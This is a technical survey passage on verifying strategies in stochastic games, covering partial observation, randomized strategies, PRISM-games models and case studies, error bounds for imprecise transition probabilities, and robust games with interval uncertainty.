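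Coarser questions, such as whether a player can win with probability 1, can be easier. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove that either one player can win with probability 1 or both can guarantee a positive chance of winning, and that an algorithm can determine which is the case. For parity objectives, which concern what happens infinitely often, even questions about probability 1 are undecidable. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2014), in *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies*, show that these questions become EXPTIME-complete if the controller may use only finite memory and the opponent sees everything.

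A fixed limit on memory makes numerical questions decidable too. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke (2024), in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games*, give a polynomial-space algorithm that decides whether a strategy within the limit guarantees a given result. The problem is NP-hard even for one player with no memory. The guarantee covers only opponents that obey their own memory limit, so an opponent that remembers more might do better. To cover every opponent, an analyst can fix the strategy and solve the opponent's MDP, as in turn-based games, letting the opponent see the whole state, including the controller's memory.

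A deadline makes the problem decidable even without a limit on memory, because only finitely many histories fit within *k* steps. The game becomes a finite tree, which always has a value, and linear programming can find that value and the best randomised strategies. Bose and colleagues note that games with hidden information and no deadline may have no value. But the tree grows quickly: if each step can produce two observations, 50 steps produce about 10<sup>15</sup> sequences.

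### Predictable coins and all-seeing opponents

A certificate for a randomised strategy assumes that the opponent cannot predict the random choices. Computers usually generate such choices with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. An opponent that knows the seed and the formula can compute each choice in advance. In the channel game, the probability of success then falls from 0.5 to 0. In hide-or-run, the opponent throws exactly when the agent runs and waits otherwise, so the guarantee falls to 0 for any deadline.

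Partial prediction does less damage in the channel game. If the opponent learns the coin's result one time in five, the message arrives with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A biased coin that chooses channel 1 with probability 0.6 also reduces the guarantee to 0.4, because the opponent will block channel 1. In other games, a tiny error can do much more damage. In hide-or-run, if the probability of running is small and software rounds it down to zero, the opponent can wait forever, and a guarantee close to 1 becomes 0.

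The timing of the agent's random choice also matters. In hide-or-run, the agent could draw its running round at the start and store it, instead of tossing a new coin each round. As de Alfaro and colleagues explain, choosing a deterministic plan at random beforehand is equivalent to randomising during play. The equivalence holds only if the plan stays secret. An opponent that can read the agent's memory would learn from a stored plan when to throw, but would learn nothing useful if the agent tossed each coin only when it had to move.

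An analyst who is unsure what the opponent knows can assume that it sees everything. Extra information can only help the opponent, so a controller that wins against an opponent with perfect observation also wins against one that sees less. Chatterjee and Doyen describe this assumption as a conservative approximation. If the opponent might also predict the controller's random choices, the analyst has to let it move after seeing the controller's current action, which turns the simultaneous game into a turn-based one.

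A safe bound that assumes an all-seeing opponent can be pessimistic. Suppose an agent hides a backup on one of ten servers and the opponent can wipe one server. If the opponent cannot see the backup, the agent can save it with probability 0.9 by choosing a server at random. An all-seeing opponent always destroys it, so the safe bound is 0.

The assumption is safe only if it applies to the opponent alone. A solver for games with full information usually lets both players see everything, which overestimates what the controller can achieve. In the example with one failed channel, such a solver would report that the agent is certain to succeed on its first attempt, although the real agent does so only half the time.

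### Nash equilibrium and the worst case

So far the opponent has wanted only to make the controller fail. When the other player has its own aims, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the channel game, the players are in equilibrium when each chooses by flipping a fair coin, and the controller's coin flip also guarantees it 0.5 against any opponent. The minimax theorem ensures that equilibrium and worst-case analysis agree whenever one player's gain is the other's loss, but in other games they can give very different answers.

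Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate this with a stag hunt, in which cooperation yields a high payoff only if others cooperate too. One agent faces a coalition of two. Each cell below gives the agent's payoff and then the coalition's.

| | Coalition does not cooperate | Half the coalition cooperates | Whole coalition cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent does not cooperate | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
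| Agent cooperates | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium that gives the agent 6 and the coalition 9. But if the agent cooperates and the coalition does not, the agent gets 0. The coalition would lose 5 by deviating, which is a reason to expect that it won't, but it might through a fault, a misunderstanding or hostility. It might also be following another equilibrium, in which neither cooperates and the agent gets 2 and the coalition 4. The agent can guarantee 2 by not cooperating, and no strategy guarantees more.

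The worst-case answer may give up a higher average payoff. If the coalition either cooperates fully or not at all, the agent does better on average by cooperating whenever the probability of full cooperation is above 1/3. That calculation requires an estimate of how the coalition will behave, and finding the equilibrium requires knowing the coalition's payoffs. The guarantee of 2 depends on neither, so it still holds if the modeller has misjudged what the coalition wants.

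## Software tools and the systems they have checked

Games that describe real systems usually have too many states to solve by hand. Analysts instead use model checkers, programs that build a game from a written description and check whether it meets given requirements. PRISM-games extends the PRISM model checker to stochastic games, including those with turns, simultaneous moves or clocks (PRISM). In an overview called *PRISM-games*, Parker (2024) counts about 40 case studies.

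### From a description to a strategy

The user describes a game as one or more modules. Each module has variables, whose values make up the state, and commands that change them. A command names an action, gives the condition under which it is available, and lists the possible updates with their probabilities. The small game needs only one module:

```
smg

player controller
  [quick], [careful], [done]
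endplayer

player opponent
  [obstruct], [sabotage]
endplayer

module job
  // 0 = start, 1 = exposed, 2 = success, 3 = failure
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [quick]    s=0  -> 0.6 : (s'=2) + 0.4 : (s'=3);
  [careful]  s=0  -> 1 : (s'=1);
  [obstruct] s=1  -> 0.5 : (s'=2) + 0.5 : (s'=0);
  [sabotage] s=1  -> 0.85 : (s'=2) + 0.15 : (s'=3);
  [done]     s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "success" = s=2;
```

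The keyword "smg" stands for stochastic multi-player game. Each action belongs to one player, and the player whose actions are available in a state chooses there. The tool checks that no state in a turn-based game offers actions of two different players, and that every state has at least one action (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, *PRISM-games*, 2017). The module includes "done" to meet the second requirement.

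To build the game, the program starts at s=0, applies every available command, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Here it finds four states and nine transitions. The user then enters a property:

```
<<controller>> Pmax=? [ F<=3 "success" ]
```

The answer is 0.8, the value that backward induction gives with three steps left. It is 0.85 with a deadline of five steps or with no deadline.

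The program can also produce the strategy that yields the number, which the user can step through in a simulator or export to a file. According to PRISM's *Instructions*, the user can also fix the strategy and check other properties of the game that remains. For example, fixing the strategy "always careful" and asking for the probability of success within five steps returns 0.75, as calculated earlier.

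The modeller can let a strategy count steps by adding a variable, much as PRISM's worked examples count rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In the small game with a three-step deadline, a counter that stops when the job ends raises the reachable states from four to ten.

Parker lists Tempest, PET and EPMC as other tools for stochastic games. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that PRISM-games needs an explicit model with all its transitions, although *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) allows the probabilities to be uncertain.

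### Players with a reason to cheat

In a microgrid, neighbouring households use electricity from local sources such as wind and solar power. Under one published protocol for avoiding peaks in demand, a household that wants to run an appliance does so at once if the current cost is below an agreed limit, and otherwise only with an agreed probability. Running an appliance for one step costs an amount equal to the number of appliances running, so the total cost per step is the square of that number. In earlier simulations, the protocol reduced both peak demand and total cost when every household followed it.

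Chen and colleagues modelled up to seven households over three days of 16 steps each and let a group of households ignore the limit whenever they liked. The group was the controller and the other households were the opponent, so the value was the benefit per household that the group could guarantee itself, measured as appliances running per unit of cost. A single household or a small group could guarantee more per household by deviating than any larger group could. The simulations fixed everyone's behaviour in advance, so they could not have revealed this weakness.

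Chen and colleagues then changed the protocol so that the grid's manager could cancel one household's job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. In the revised model, full cooperation gives the best result and small groups no longer gain by deviating.

In a study with simultaneous moves, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also made the controller the player who might cheat, here a customer requesting services from three providers. The providers are the opponent, and they use a trust score to decide whether to accept a request and at what price. The score falls when the customer fails to pay, and the providers share information about non-payment. In an earlier turn-based model, the customer had to finish dealing with one provider, and the trust score had to be updated, before the customer could approach another. With simultaneous moves, the customer can approach several providers at once and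 get more services without paying before the providers can warn each other. Cutting the trust score more sharply after a missed payment reduces the number of unpaid services.

### Deadlines for sensors and intruders

Chen and colleagues also checked a protocol that up to five sensors use to agree on the best of three targets. Each sensor has a preferred target and a level of confidence in it, and can sleep, explore or compare preferences with another sensor. The controller runs some of the sensors, and the others act as the opponent and may take any action, as faulty sensors might.

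The analysis starts with every sensor preferring the worst target. It gives the probability that the controlled sensors can return the network to a good state within *n* steps. In one version, a state is good if the controlled sensors can make every sensor choose the best target within 10 more steps with probability above 0.9. The network recovers faster when more sensors are controlled.

In another version, a state is good if the controlled sensors can get all the sensors to choose the best target while using less than 0.5 millijoules on average. A single controlled sensor then does better than any larger group. Chen and colleagues conclude that small groups can use resources more efficiently. But the limit covers only the controlled sensors' energy, so a larger group has to run more sensors on the same total. A limit per sensor, or for the whole network, might give a different ranking.

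A deadline can also be random. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), an attacker moves through a network while the defender is idle and wins by reaching a target before the idle period ends. The number of moves available, *N*, is random, and after *c* moves the attacker gets another with probability Pr(*N* ≥ *c* + 1 | *N* ≥ *c*). If *N* is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, an attacker three moves from its target reaches it with probability 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The state has to include *c* unless the chance of another move is constant, and here it falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

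These tools are often used in computer security. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) mentions threat analyses of real-world scenarios, with information taken from technical knowledge bases.

### What counts as a state and a move

*Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) models a robot arm that arranges blocks while a person may move them. The robot is the controller and the person is the opponent. Real movement is continuous and both can move at once, so the researchers had to decide what to treat as a state, a move and a turn.

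Their states record which block is at which location, but not exact positions or speeds. The locations are a few named places, each gripper or hand, and "Else", which covers everywhere not listed. The robot can grasp or place a block, and each action can fail with a known probability. The person can move blocks to any location and can interrupt the robot except while it is grasping or placing a block.

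The person's turns were harder to define. Earlier models limited the person's total interventions, for example to 30. Muvvala and colleagues object that after the 30th, the robot would act as if the person would never interfere again, even though the earlier interventions give it reason to expect more. They tried two alternatives. In the first, the person gets one move for every robot move, so the person can undo everything and the robot cannot guarantee that it will finish. In the second, there is a 5 per cent chance at every state that the person stops intervening for good, and the robot can finish. That guarantee depends on this assumption and would not hold for a person who never stops.

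Muvvala and colleagues also ran their strategies on a real robot, which played tic-tac-toe against a person. In the model, either player may accidentally put a marker in a cell near the intended one. When maximising its own chance of winning, the robot placed its markers near crowded cells, where there were fewer ways to miss. When minimising the person's chance of winning, it left as many empty cells as possible around the person's best move, so that a slip was more likely. These runs are evidence that a physical robot can carry out the computed strategies. Testing the computed probabilities would require playing many games and counting the wins, which the researchers do not report doing. The microgrid, sensor and customer studies included no tests outside their models.

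### When a coarse model is safe

Every model leaves out detail, which can make the computed guarantee too high. Suppose half of the jobs in the small game are easy and half are hard, and the opponent can tell them apart but the agent cannot. The quick way succeeds with probability 0.8 on an easy job and 0.4 on a hard one, which averages to the 0.6 in the table. The other probabilities are the same for both.

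With three steps, the agent takes the careful way first and, if sent back, the quick way. On a hard job the opponent obstructs, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. On an easy job the opponent sabotages instead, because the agent then succeeds with probability 0.85, compared with 0.9 under obstruction. The average over the two kinds of job is 0.775, which is below the small game's guarantee of 0.8. The guarantee is false even though every probability in the small game is a correct average.

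A safe coarse model lets the opponent decide whether the job is easy or hard. The quick way is then worth 0.4, and the value with three steps is 0.7. The 0.7 is still a valid guarantee because it is lower than the true value of 0.775.

More generally, a modeller can merge several states and let the opponent decide which of them the game is really in. The opponent must keep every move it has in any of those states, while the controller may keep only the actions available in all of them. The merged state may count as a success only if all the original states do. The opponent can then copy anything that could happen in the detailed game, so the value of the coarse game cannot be higher than the true value.

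Discarding known frequencies can make an analysis very pessimistic. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) keep some of these frequencies when they turn continuous systems into finite models. In one of their models, each action leads to a cluster of states with a fixed probability, and only the choice of state within the cluster is left open. They prove that this gives tighter guarantees than assigning each transition a range of probabilities.

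The robot model does not meet these conditions. "Else" can include both a block beside the robot and a block the person has put out of reach, although the robot can grasp only the first. The model also rules out interruptions during a grasp, which takes a move away from the person. Both simplifications could make the computed probability too high.

Replacing simultaneous moves with turns can make results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Parker calls a turn-based version of the investor game "too pessimistic" because the opponent sees more than it really would. In the customer study, turns prevented the customer, who was the potential cheat, from making several requests at once, so the providers looked safer than they were.

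### Growth in the number of states

States multiply when a model has several parts. Ten copies of the small game running side by side have 4<sup>10</sup> states, or about a million. The table gives the largest version that each study solved. The studies used different computers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Largest version | States | Time to build | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
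| Microgrid | 7 households | 6,241,312 | 211 s | 1,055 s |
| Sensors | 5 sensors | 100,032 | 3 s | 6 s |
| Customer and providers | 9 services | 2,993,308 | 269 s | 4,262 s |
| Robot and person | 5 blocks, 9 locations | 2,304,288 | 90 s | 678 s |

The customer model took four times as long to solve as the microgrid model, although it has half as many states. With simultaneous moves, the program has to solve a matrix game in every state in every round. For the robot, adding a ninth location tripled the number of states and increased the solving time from 61 to 678 seconds. With ten locations, the researchers' script ran out of memory.

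At first, building the model was the bottleneck in the robot study. PRISM-games could not build a model larger than three blocks and eight locations, because its language works best for models with a regular structure and this model is a flat list of arrangements. Muvvala and colleagues wrote a script that lists every state and transition and passes them directly to the solver. This made construction about 100 times faster, and solving then took most of the time.

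Symbolic methods encode each state as a string of bits and store the game as a decision diagram rather than a list of states. The diagram is a graph in which each node tests one bit and any repeated part is stored only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared this method with explicit lists. For a model of a robot navigating near a human, with 8.7 million states, construction took 2.7 seconds with the symbolic method and 10,010 seconds with the explicit one. For a version with 17 million states, the explicit method ran out of memory, while the symbolic one took 4.8 seconds and needed a diagram of only 118,262 nodes.

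Diagrams speed up solving less reliably. Value iteration on an investor model with 4 million states took 16 seconds with diagrams and 170 with lists. On a scheduling model with 9.6 million states, it took 6,624 seconds with diagrams and 1,268 with lists. A diagram is small only if many states share the same values, and value iteration can produce a different value for almost every state. Strategies took less space as diagrams in every case that Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured. The investor model's strategy needed 0.3 megabytes instead of 15.5.

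A small model can still be slow to solve if the requirement is complicated. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche report a model of a car driving through a village that has only 501 states but took 2,603 seconds to solve. The requirement combines three objectives, which are reaching the destination, avoiding accidents and using good roads. For each state, the program has to compute the whole set of achievable trade-offs between them instead of a single number.

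## When the transition probabilities are only approximately known

The certificate for the small game assumes that the quick way succeeds exactly six times in ten, but nobody knows a real probability that precisely. An engineer may have estimated it from a few hundred trials or copied it from a data sheet. How much an error matters depends largely on the deadline. Over a few steps, a small error in the probabilities causes a small error in the value. Without a deadline, an error of one in a thousand can cause verification to miss that a system is certain to fail eventually.

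### How errors add up

Suppose every next-state distribution in the model is within total variation distance ε of the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of next states. If the quick way succeeds with probability 0.6 in the model but 0.59 in reality, the distance is 0.01.

Let *v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) be the value of reaching the target within *k* steps in the model, and *v*′<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) the value in the true game. Then

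|*v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) − *v*′<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*)| ≤ *k*ε.

The proof is by induction. With no steps left, the two values are equal, because both are 1 in target states and 0 elsewhere. Now suppose the values for *k* − 1 steps differ by at most (*k* − 1)ε. Take any action, and let *P* and *P*′ be its modelled and true next-state distributions. The difference between its two averages has two parts:

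Σ *P* *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub> − Σ *P*′ *v*′<sub>*k*−1</sub> = Σ (*P* − *P*′) *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + Σ *P*′ (*v*<sub>*k*−1</sub> − *v*′<sub>*k*−1</sub>).

The first part comes from using the wrong probabilities for one step, and its size is at most ε because *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub> lies between 0 and 1. The second part is an average of the errors in the later values, so its size is at most (*k* − 1)ε. Each action's value therefore changes by at most *k*ε. Taking a maximum or minimum over actions cannot enlarge the largest change, and neither can solving a matrix game, so the bound also holds for simultaneous moves.

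The same argument works for a fixed strategy. If a strategy guarantees *v* in the model, it guarantees at least *v* − *k*ε in the true game. With ε = 0.01 and a deadline of five steps, a guarantee of 0.85 falls no lower than 0.80. With 100 steps, *k*ε is 1, so the bound is negative and gives no guarantee.

A slightly better bound comes from imagining the model and the real system running side by side, using the same random draws wherever possible. At each step they separate with probability at most ε, so they stay together for *k* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. The values therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, this is 0.63, still too large to be of much use.

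Counting only the moves whose probabilities are uncertain helps more. In the small game, the careful way always leads to "exposed", so a five-step run contains at most three uncertain moves, and the loss is at most 3ε.

### Errors in expected rewards

For rewards the bound grows with the square of the deadline, because one wrong step can affect every reward after it. Suppose each step earns between 0 and *R*. With *k* steps left, the rewards after the current step total between 0 and (*k* − 1)*R*, so using the wrong probabilities for this step changes the expected total by at most ε(*k* − 1)*R*. Adding up these errors over all the steps gives

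|*w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) − *w*′<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*)| ≤ ε*R* · *k*(*k* − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and *R* = 1, the error over five steps is at most 0.1, which is 2 per cent of the largest possible total of 5. Over 100 steps it is at most 49.5, almost half of the largest possible total of 100.

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, prove a bound of this kind by tracking the probability of being in each state and showing that this distribution moves away from the modelled one by at most the one-step error at each step. Their bound is ε*Rk*² in the notation used here, about twice as large, because they also allow negative rewards down to −*R*. They prove it for every fixed pair of strategies, so it also holds for the value.

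### Without a deadline

Suppose a machine in a safe state always stays there according to the model, but in reality it fails with probability 0.001 at each step. The probability of eventual failure is then 0 in the model and 1 in reality. No bound that shrinks with ε can cover this case, since the true probability is still 1 when the chance of failure at each step is one in a billion. Within 100 steps, however, the machine fails with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.095, which is just below the *k*ε bound of 0.1.

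The model wrongly left out a transition, so one of its distributions had the wrong support, meaning the set of next states with probability above zero. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves that the value cannot suddenly jump like this if the model has the right supports. As the errors in the probabilities shrink to zero, so does the error in the value, even with simultaneous moves. In turn-based games, a memoryless deterministic strategy that is optimal in the model is also nearly optimal in the true game if the errors are small enough.

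The acceptable error in the transition probabilities depends on the rarest events in the model. Suppose that at each step a job succeeds with probability 0.001, fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues. The value, the probability that the job eventually succeeds, is 0.5. If the probability of failure is really 0.002, the value is 1/3, so an error of 0.001 changes it by about 0.17. If both probabilities were one in a million, an error of one in a million would have the same effect. The value depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the probabilities of rare events are the hardest to measure.

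The induction above also bounds the error in a game with no deadline, provided the game is sure to end soon. If the expected number of steps before the end is at most *N* in the model, whatever the players do, the error is at most *N*ε. In the small game *N* is 4, so an ε of 0.01 gives an error of at most 0.04 even with no deadline. In the safe loop *N* is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. In place of the missing deadline, He and Parker also use a limit on how long play lasts, equal to the number of states divided by the worst-case probability of reaching the target within as many steps as there are states.

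Less is known about long-run payoffs. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) studies players who are unsure how much weight to give early and late payoffs. In finite games between two players with opposed interests, a single strategy can be nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar weightings, although it may have to depend on past play. Neyman leaves open the problem of robustness to imprecise transition probabilities.

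### Robust games

The *k*ε bound allows for an error at every step, always in the most harmful direction. A robust game replaces this general allowance with a calculation for the particular game. The modeller gives each state *s* and action *a* an uncertainty set *U*(*s*, *a*), which contains all the next-state distributions considered possible. The most common kind gives an interval for each probability, usually estimated from data. An imaginary player called nature then picks the distribution that is worst for the controller. For a deadline of *k* steps, the robust value is

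*v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*P* ∈ *U*(*s*,*a*)</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′) · *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′) if the controller chooses in *s*,

with min<sub>*a*</sub> in place of max<sub>*a*</sub> if the opponent chooses.

When each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval, nature's choice is easy to compute. The algorithm gives each next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remainder, starting with the worst state. Suppose three next states have values 0, 0.5 and 1, and each may have a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Each gets 0.2, which leaves 0.4. The worst state gets 0.3 of this, which brings it to its limit, and the middle one gets the other 0.1. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

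In the small game, suppose the quick way succeeds with probability 0.5 to 0.7, an obstructed attempt with probability 0.4 to 0.6, and a sabotaged attempt with probability 0.8 to 0.9. The worst case is always the lowest chance of success in each range.

| Steps left | Original value of start | Robust value of start | Robust value of exposed | Loss at start | *k*ε with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
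| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With five steps left, the agent takes the careful way and reaches "exposed" with four left. There, obstruction would give a value of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 and sabotage 0.8, so the opponent sabotages. The robust value is 0.8, a loss of 0.05, while the general bound allows up to 0.5. The loss is small because sabotage ends the game after a single uncertain move.

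If the transition probabilities were instead the most favorable to the controller within their intervals, the value with five steps would be 0.9. So if the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true value is between 0.8 and 0.9.

The controller's best strategy in this example is the same as before. In other games it changes, because a robust controller prefers an action known to succeed with probability 0.75 to one with an estimated success probability of 0.8 and an interval from 0.6 to 1.

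### Nature joins the opponent

Nature and the opponent both play against the controller, so one player can make both their choices. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, published in January 2026, uses this idea to turn a robust game with simultaneous moves into an ordinary one. After the players choose their actions, play enters an extra state, where the opponent picks a distribution from the uncertainty set. Chance then selects the next state as usual. A proof in the same paper shows that the ordinary game's value equals the robust value, so the existing theory and algorithms apply.

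The opponent needs only finitely many of the infinitely many probabilities in an interval. The average it minimises is linear in the probabilities, so the minimum always occurs at a corner of the uncertainty set. For the quick way, the corners are 0.5 and 0.7. Larger sets can have a great many corners. If an action has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, a corner puts ten of them at the lower limit and ten at the upper, so there are 184,756 corners. The software avoids listing them by assigning as much probability as possible to the worst state, then to the next worst, and so on. It never builds the extra states.

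The value is provably the same whether nature waits until both players have chosen their actions or fixes all the probabilities before play begins and lets the players see them. The uncertainty set therefore contains a worst game in which the controller can guarantee no more than the robust value, even if it knows the probabilities. In the small game, the worst game's probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. With a deadline, these probabilities may change from step to step, because nature's worst choice can depend on the number of steps left.

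In *Polytopal Stochastic Games*, Castro and D'Argenio (2025) study turn-based games and allow any uncertainty set that linear inequalities can describe. Such a set can relate the probabilities of an action's outcomes to each other, which intervals cannot do. They prove that these games have a value, that memoryless deterministic strategies are optimal, and that an ordinary stochastic game using only the corners of the uncertainty sets has the same value. Deciding whether the value reaches a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, as it is for games with exact probabilities, even though the number of corners can be exponential.

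In their example, one robot tries to cross a grid of uneven ground while another tries to catch it. A command may fail and leave the robot sliding in some direction. On flat ground with a roughness of 0.2, the inequalities require the chance of sliding left to be at least 0.8 times the chance of sliding right, and vice versa. They also cap the chance that a command works at 0.8 but set no lower limit above zero. In the worst case, every command can therefore fail. To get a useful guarantee, a modeller has to exclude such cases as well as include the realistic ones.

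### Benchmarks

The January 2026 work also added robust games to PRISM-games. The researchers took existing models and let every probability other than 0 and 1 vary by up to 0.01 in either direction in most models, and by up to 1/257 in Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel. The table gives some of the solving times on a laptop chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | States | Solution | Exact probabilities | Intervals |
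|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot coordination | 20,450 | worst case | 16 s | 32 s |
| Customer and providers | 104,897 | worst case | 3,526 s | 3,729 s |
| Aloha | 413,035 | worst case | 226 s | 292 s |
| Robot coordination | 20,450 | equilibrium | 9 s | 2,896 s |
| Aloha | 413,035 | equilibrium | 4 s | 3,306 s |

Worst-case analysis took at most about twice as long with probability intervals as with exact probabilities. On the largest Aloha model, with over two million states, it was slightly faster with intervals (4,261 seconds instead of 4,670) because the values converged in fewer iterations. Computing time is therefore rarely a reason to treat estimated probabilities as exact in a worst-case analysis.

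Even small intervals can noticeably change the answer. In a model of radio jamming, letting the probabilities vary by 0.01 lowered the user's guaranteed chance of sending at least half the messages from 0.77 to 0.71.

### Why a robust equilibrium may not exist

The equilibria in the table took hundreds of times longer to compute because the software has to test each candidate against every possible set of probabilities. A robust Nash equilibrium must be an equilibrium in every game that the uncertainty set allows. Sometimes no combination of strategies meets this condition, even though each game has its own equilibrium.

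*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* gives an example in which one player chooses between two actions that reach its target with unknown probabilities *p* and *q*. Only the action with the larger probability is a best reply, so no choice is best both when *p* is larger and when *q* is larger. Tossing a coin to choose between the actions is not best in either case.

Suppose both probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A player that always takes the first action could gain as much as 0.2 by switching. Choosing the action by a fair coin flip reduces the largest possible gain to 0.1, and no other strategy does better. An approximate robust equilibrium therefore exists if the tolerated gain is at least 0.1, but not if it is smaller.

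Worst-case guarantees don't have this problem. Either action guarantees the player 0.4, and no strategy guarantees more. The other action may turn out to have been better, but the guarantee still holds.

### Errors that move together

The robust recursion lets the transition probabilities vary independently for each state and action. Researchers call such an uncertainty set rectangular, because two independent intervals form a rectangle. But in practice, one cause often affects several probabilities. For example, an overloaded server might make both the quick way and an obstructed attempt less likely to succeed.

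Treating linked errors as independent is safe if the intervals are wide enough, because it only adds possible combinations of probabilities, but it can make the guarantee much too low. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) describes two companies that share a river and decide at each step whether to treat their wastewater. When only one does, normal water becomes high-quality with probability 0.5 + *x*, and high-quality water stays that way with probability 0.75 − *x*, where *x* is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.25. Starting from normal water, one company alone can ensure high quality after two steps with probability (0.5 + *x*)(0.75 − *x*), which is never below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary independently, both could be 0.5, and the guarantee would fall to 0.25.

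Shared errors are harder to analyse because the worst case need not be at a corner. In the small game, suppose the quick way succeeds with probability 0.6 + *x* and an obstructed attempt with probability 0.5 − *x*, where *x* is between −0.1 and 0.1. With three steps, the agent's plan is again careful, then quick. Against obstruction it succeeds with probability

(0.5 − *x*) + (0.5 + *x*)(0.6 + *x*) = 0.8 + 0.1*x* + *x*².

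The minimum is 0.7975, at *x* = −0.05. Checking only the two ends of the range would give 0.8, which is too high. Independent intervals would give 0.7, which is safe but much lower than necessary.

Berthon and colleagues work out how the difficulty of verification depends on the kind of uncertainty. The middle column below covers reaching a target in a one-player model, whatever the player does. The last column covers requirements about what a coalition can achieve when its members see only part of the state and have limited memory.

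| What is unknown | Reaching a target | Coalition requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability, within ε | P | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |
| A fixed number of shared parameters | NP ∩ coNP | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |
| Any number of shared parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ<sub>3</sub><sup>ℝ</sup> |

P stands for polynomial time, and Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with an oracle for NP. Problems in ∀ℝ amount to deciding whether a condition on polynomials holds for all real numbers. For Σ<sub>3</sub><sup>ℝ</sup>, the condition has the form "there are numbers such that for all others there are still others". The entries are upper bounds, so some of these problems may be easier. The two Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> results also require the coalition to use deterministic strategies.

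These results help explain why most software uses independent intervals. If the resulting guarantee is too low, a modeller can sometimes add the shared cause to the state, provided the agent can observe it.

### Repeated failures and drift

Linked outcomes are more dangerous than linked errors in the estimates. Suppose an agent may try a connection ten times, and records show that half of all attempts succeed. A model that puts each attempt's chance of success between 0.49 and 0.51 gives the agent a probability of at least 1 − 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.9988, of connecting within ten attempts. But the failures may all come from outages that last longer than ten attempts. If half of all runs fall entirely within an outage, the agent connects in only half of its runs, and the guarantee is false even though the measured average was right.

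An interval therefore has to contain the chance of success at each step given the full history. After nine failures in a row, that chance may be far below the average. In this example the interval would have to extend down to zero, so the guarantee would also be zero. Adding the outage to the state as a chance event, with its measured frequency, gives the correct answer of 0.5.

Probabilities can also change slowly as equipment wears out or other users change their habits. The robust recursion covers such changes only while the probabilities stay within their intervals, because nature chooses new values from those intervals at every step. If the chance that the quick way succeeds drops to 0.4 while the other two probabilities are at their lower limits, the agent's guarantee with five steps falls from 0.8 to 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.784.

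The proof of the *k*ε bound also works if the error differs from step to step, in which case the bound is the sum of the errors. If the true probabilities move a further 0.001 away from the model at each step, the bound is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + *k*), which is 0.055 after ten steps and exceeds 1 after 45. A certificate for a system that drifts therefore needs an expiry date, or regular measurements to confirm that the probabilities are still inside their intervals.

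### Missing transitions

Robust methods usually assume that the modeller knows the support of every distribution. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, each transition is either impossible or has a probability interval with a lower limit above zero. Chatterjee argues that this is often realistic, because engineers typically know which variables an action can change and are unsure only about the probabilities. The argument is stronger for software with a fixed set of outcomes than for a machine that can fail in unforeseen ways.

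The robust value can also depend more on the modeller's assumptions than on the data. Suppose an action succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing, and the agent may repeat it forever. If the true probability could be 0, the robust value is 0. If the modeller assumes that success is possible and sets the lower limit at 0.00001, the robust value is 1, although the agent might need 100,000 attempts on average. This is the lower limit that He and Parker use in their software, for transitions they already know to be possible. With a deadline of 100 steps, the choice hardly matters, since the robust value is either 0 or about 0.001.

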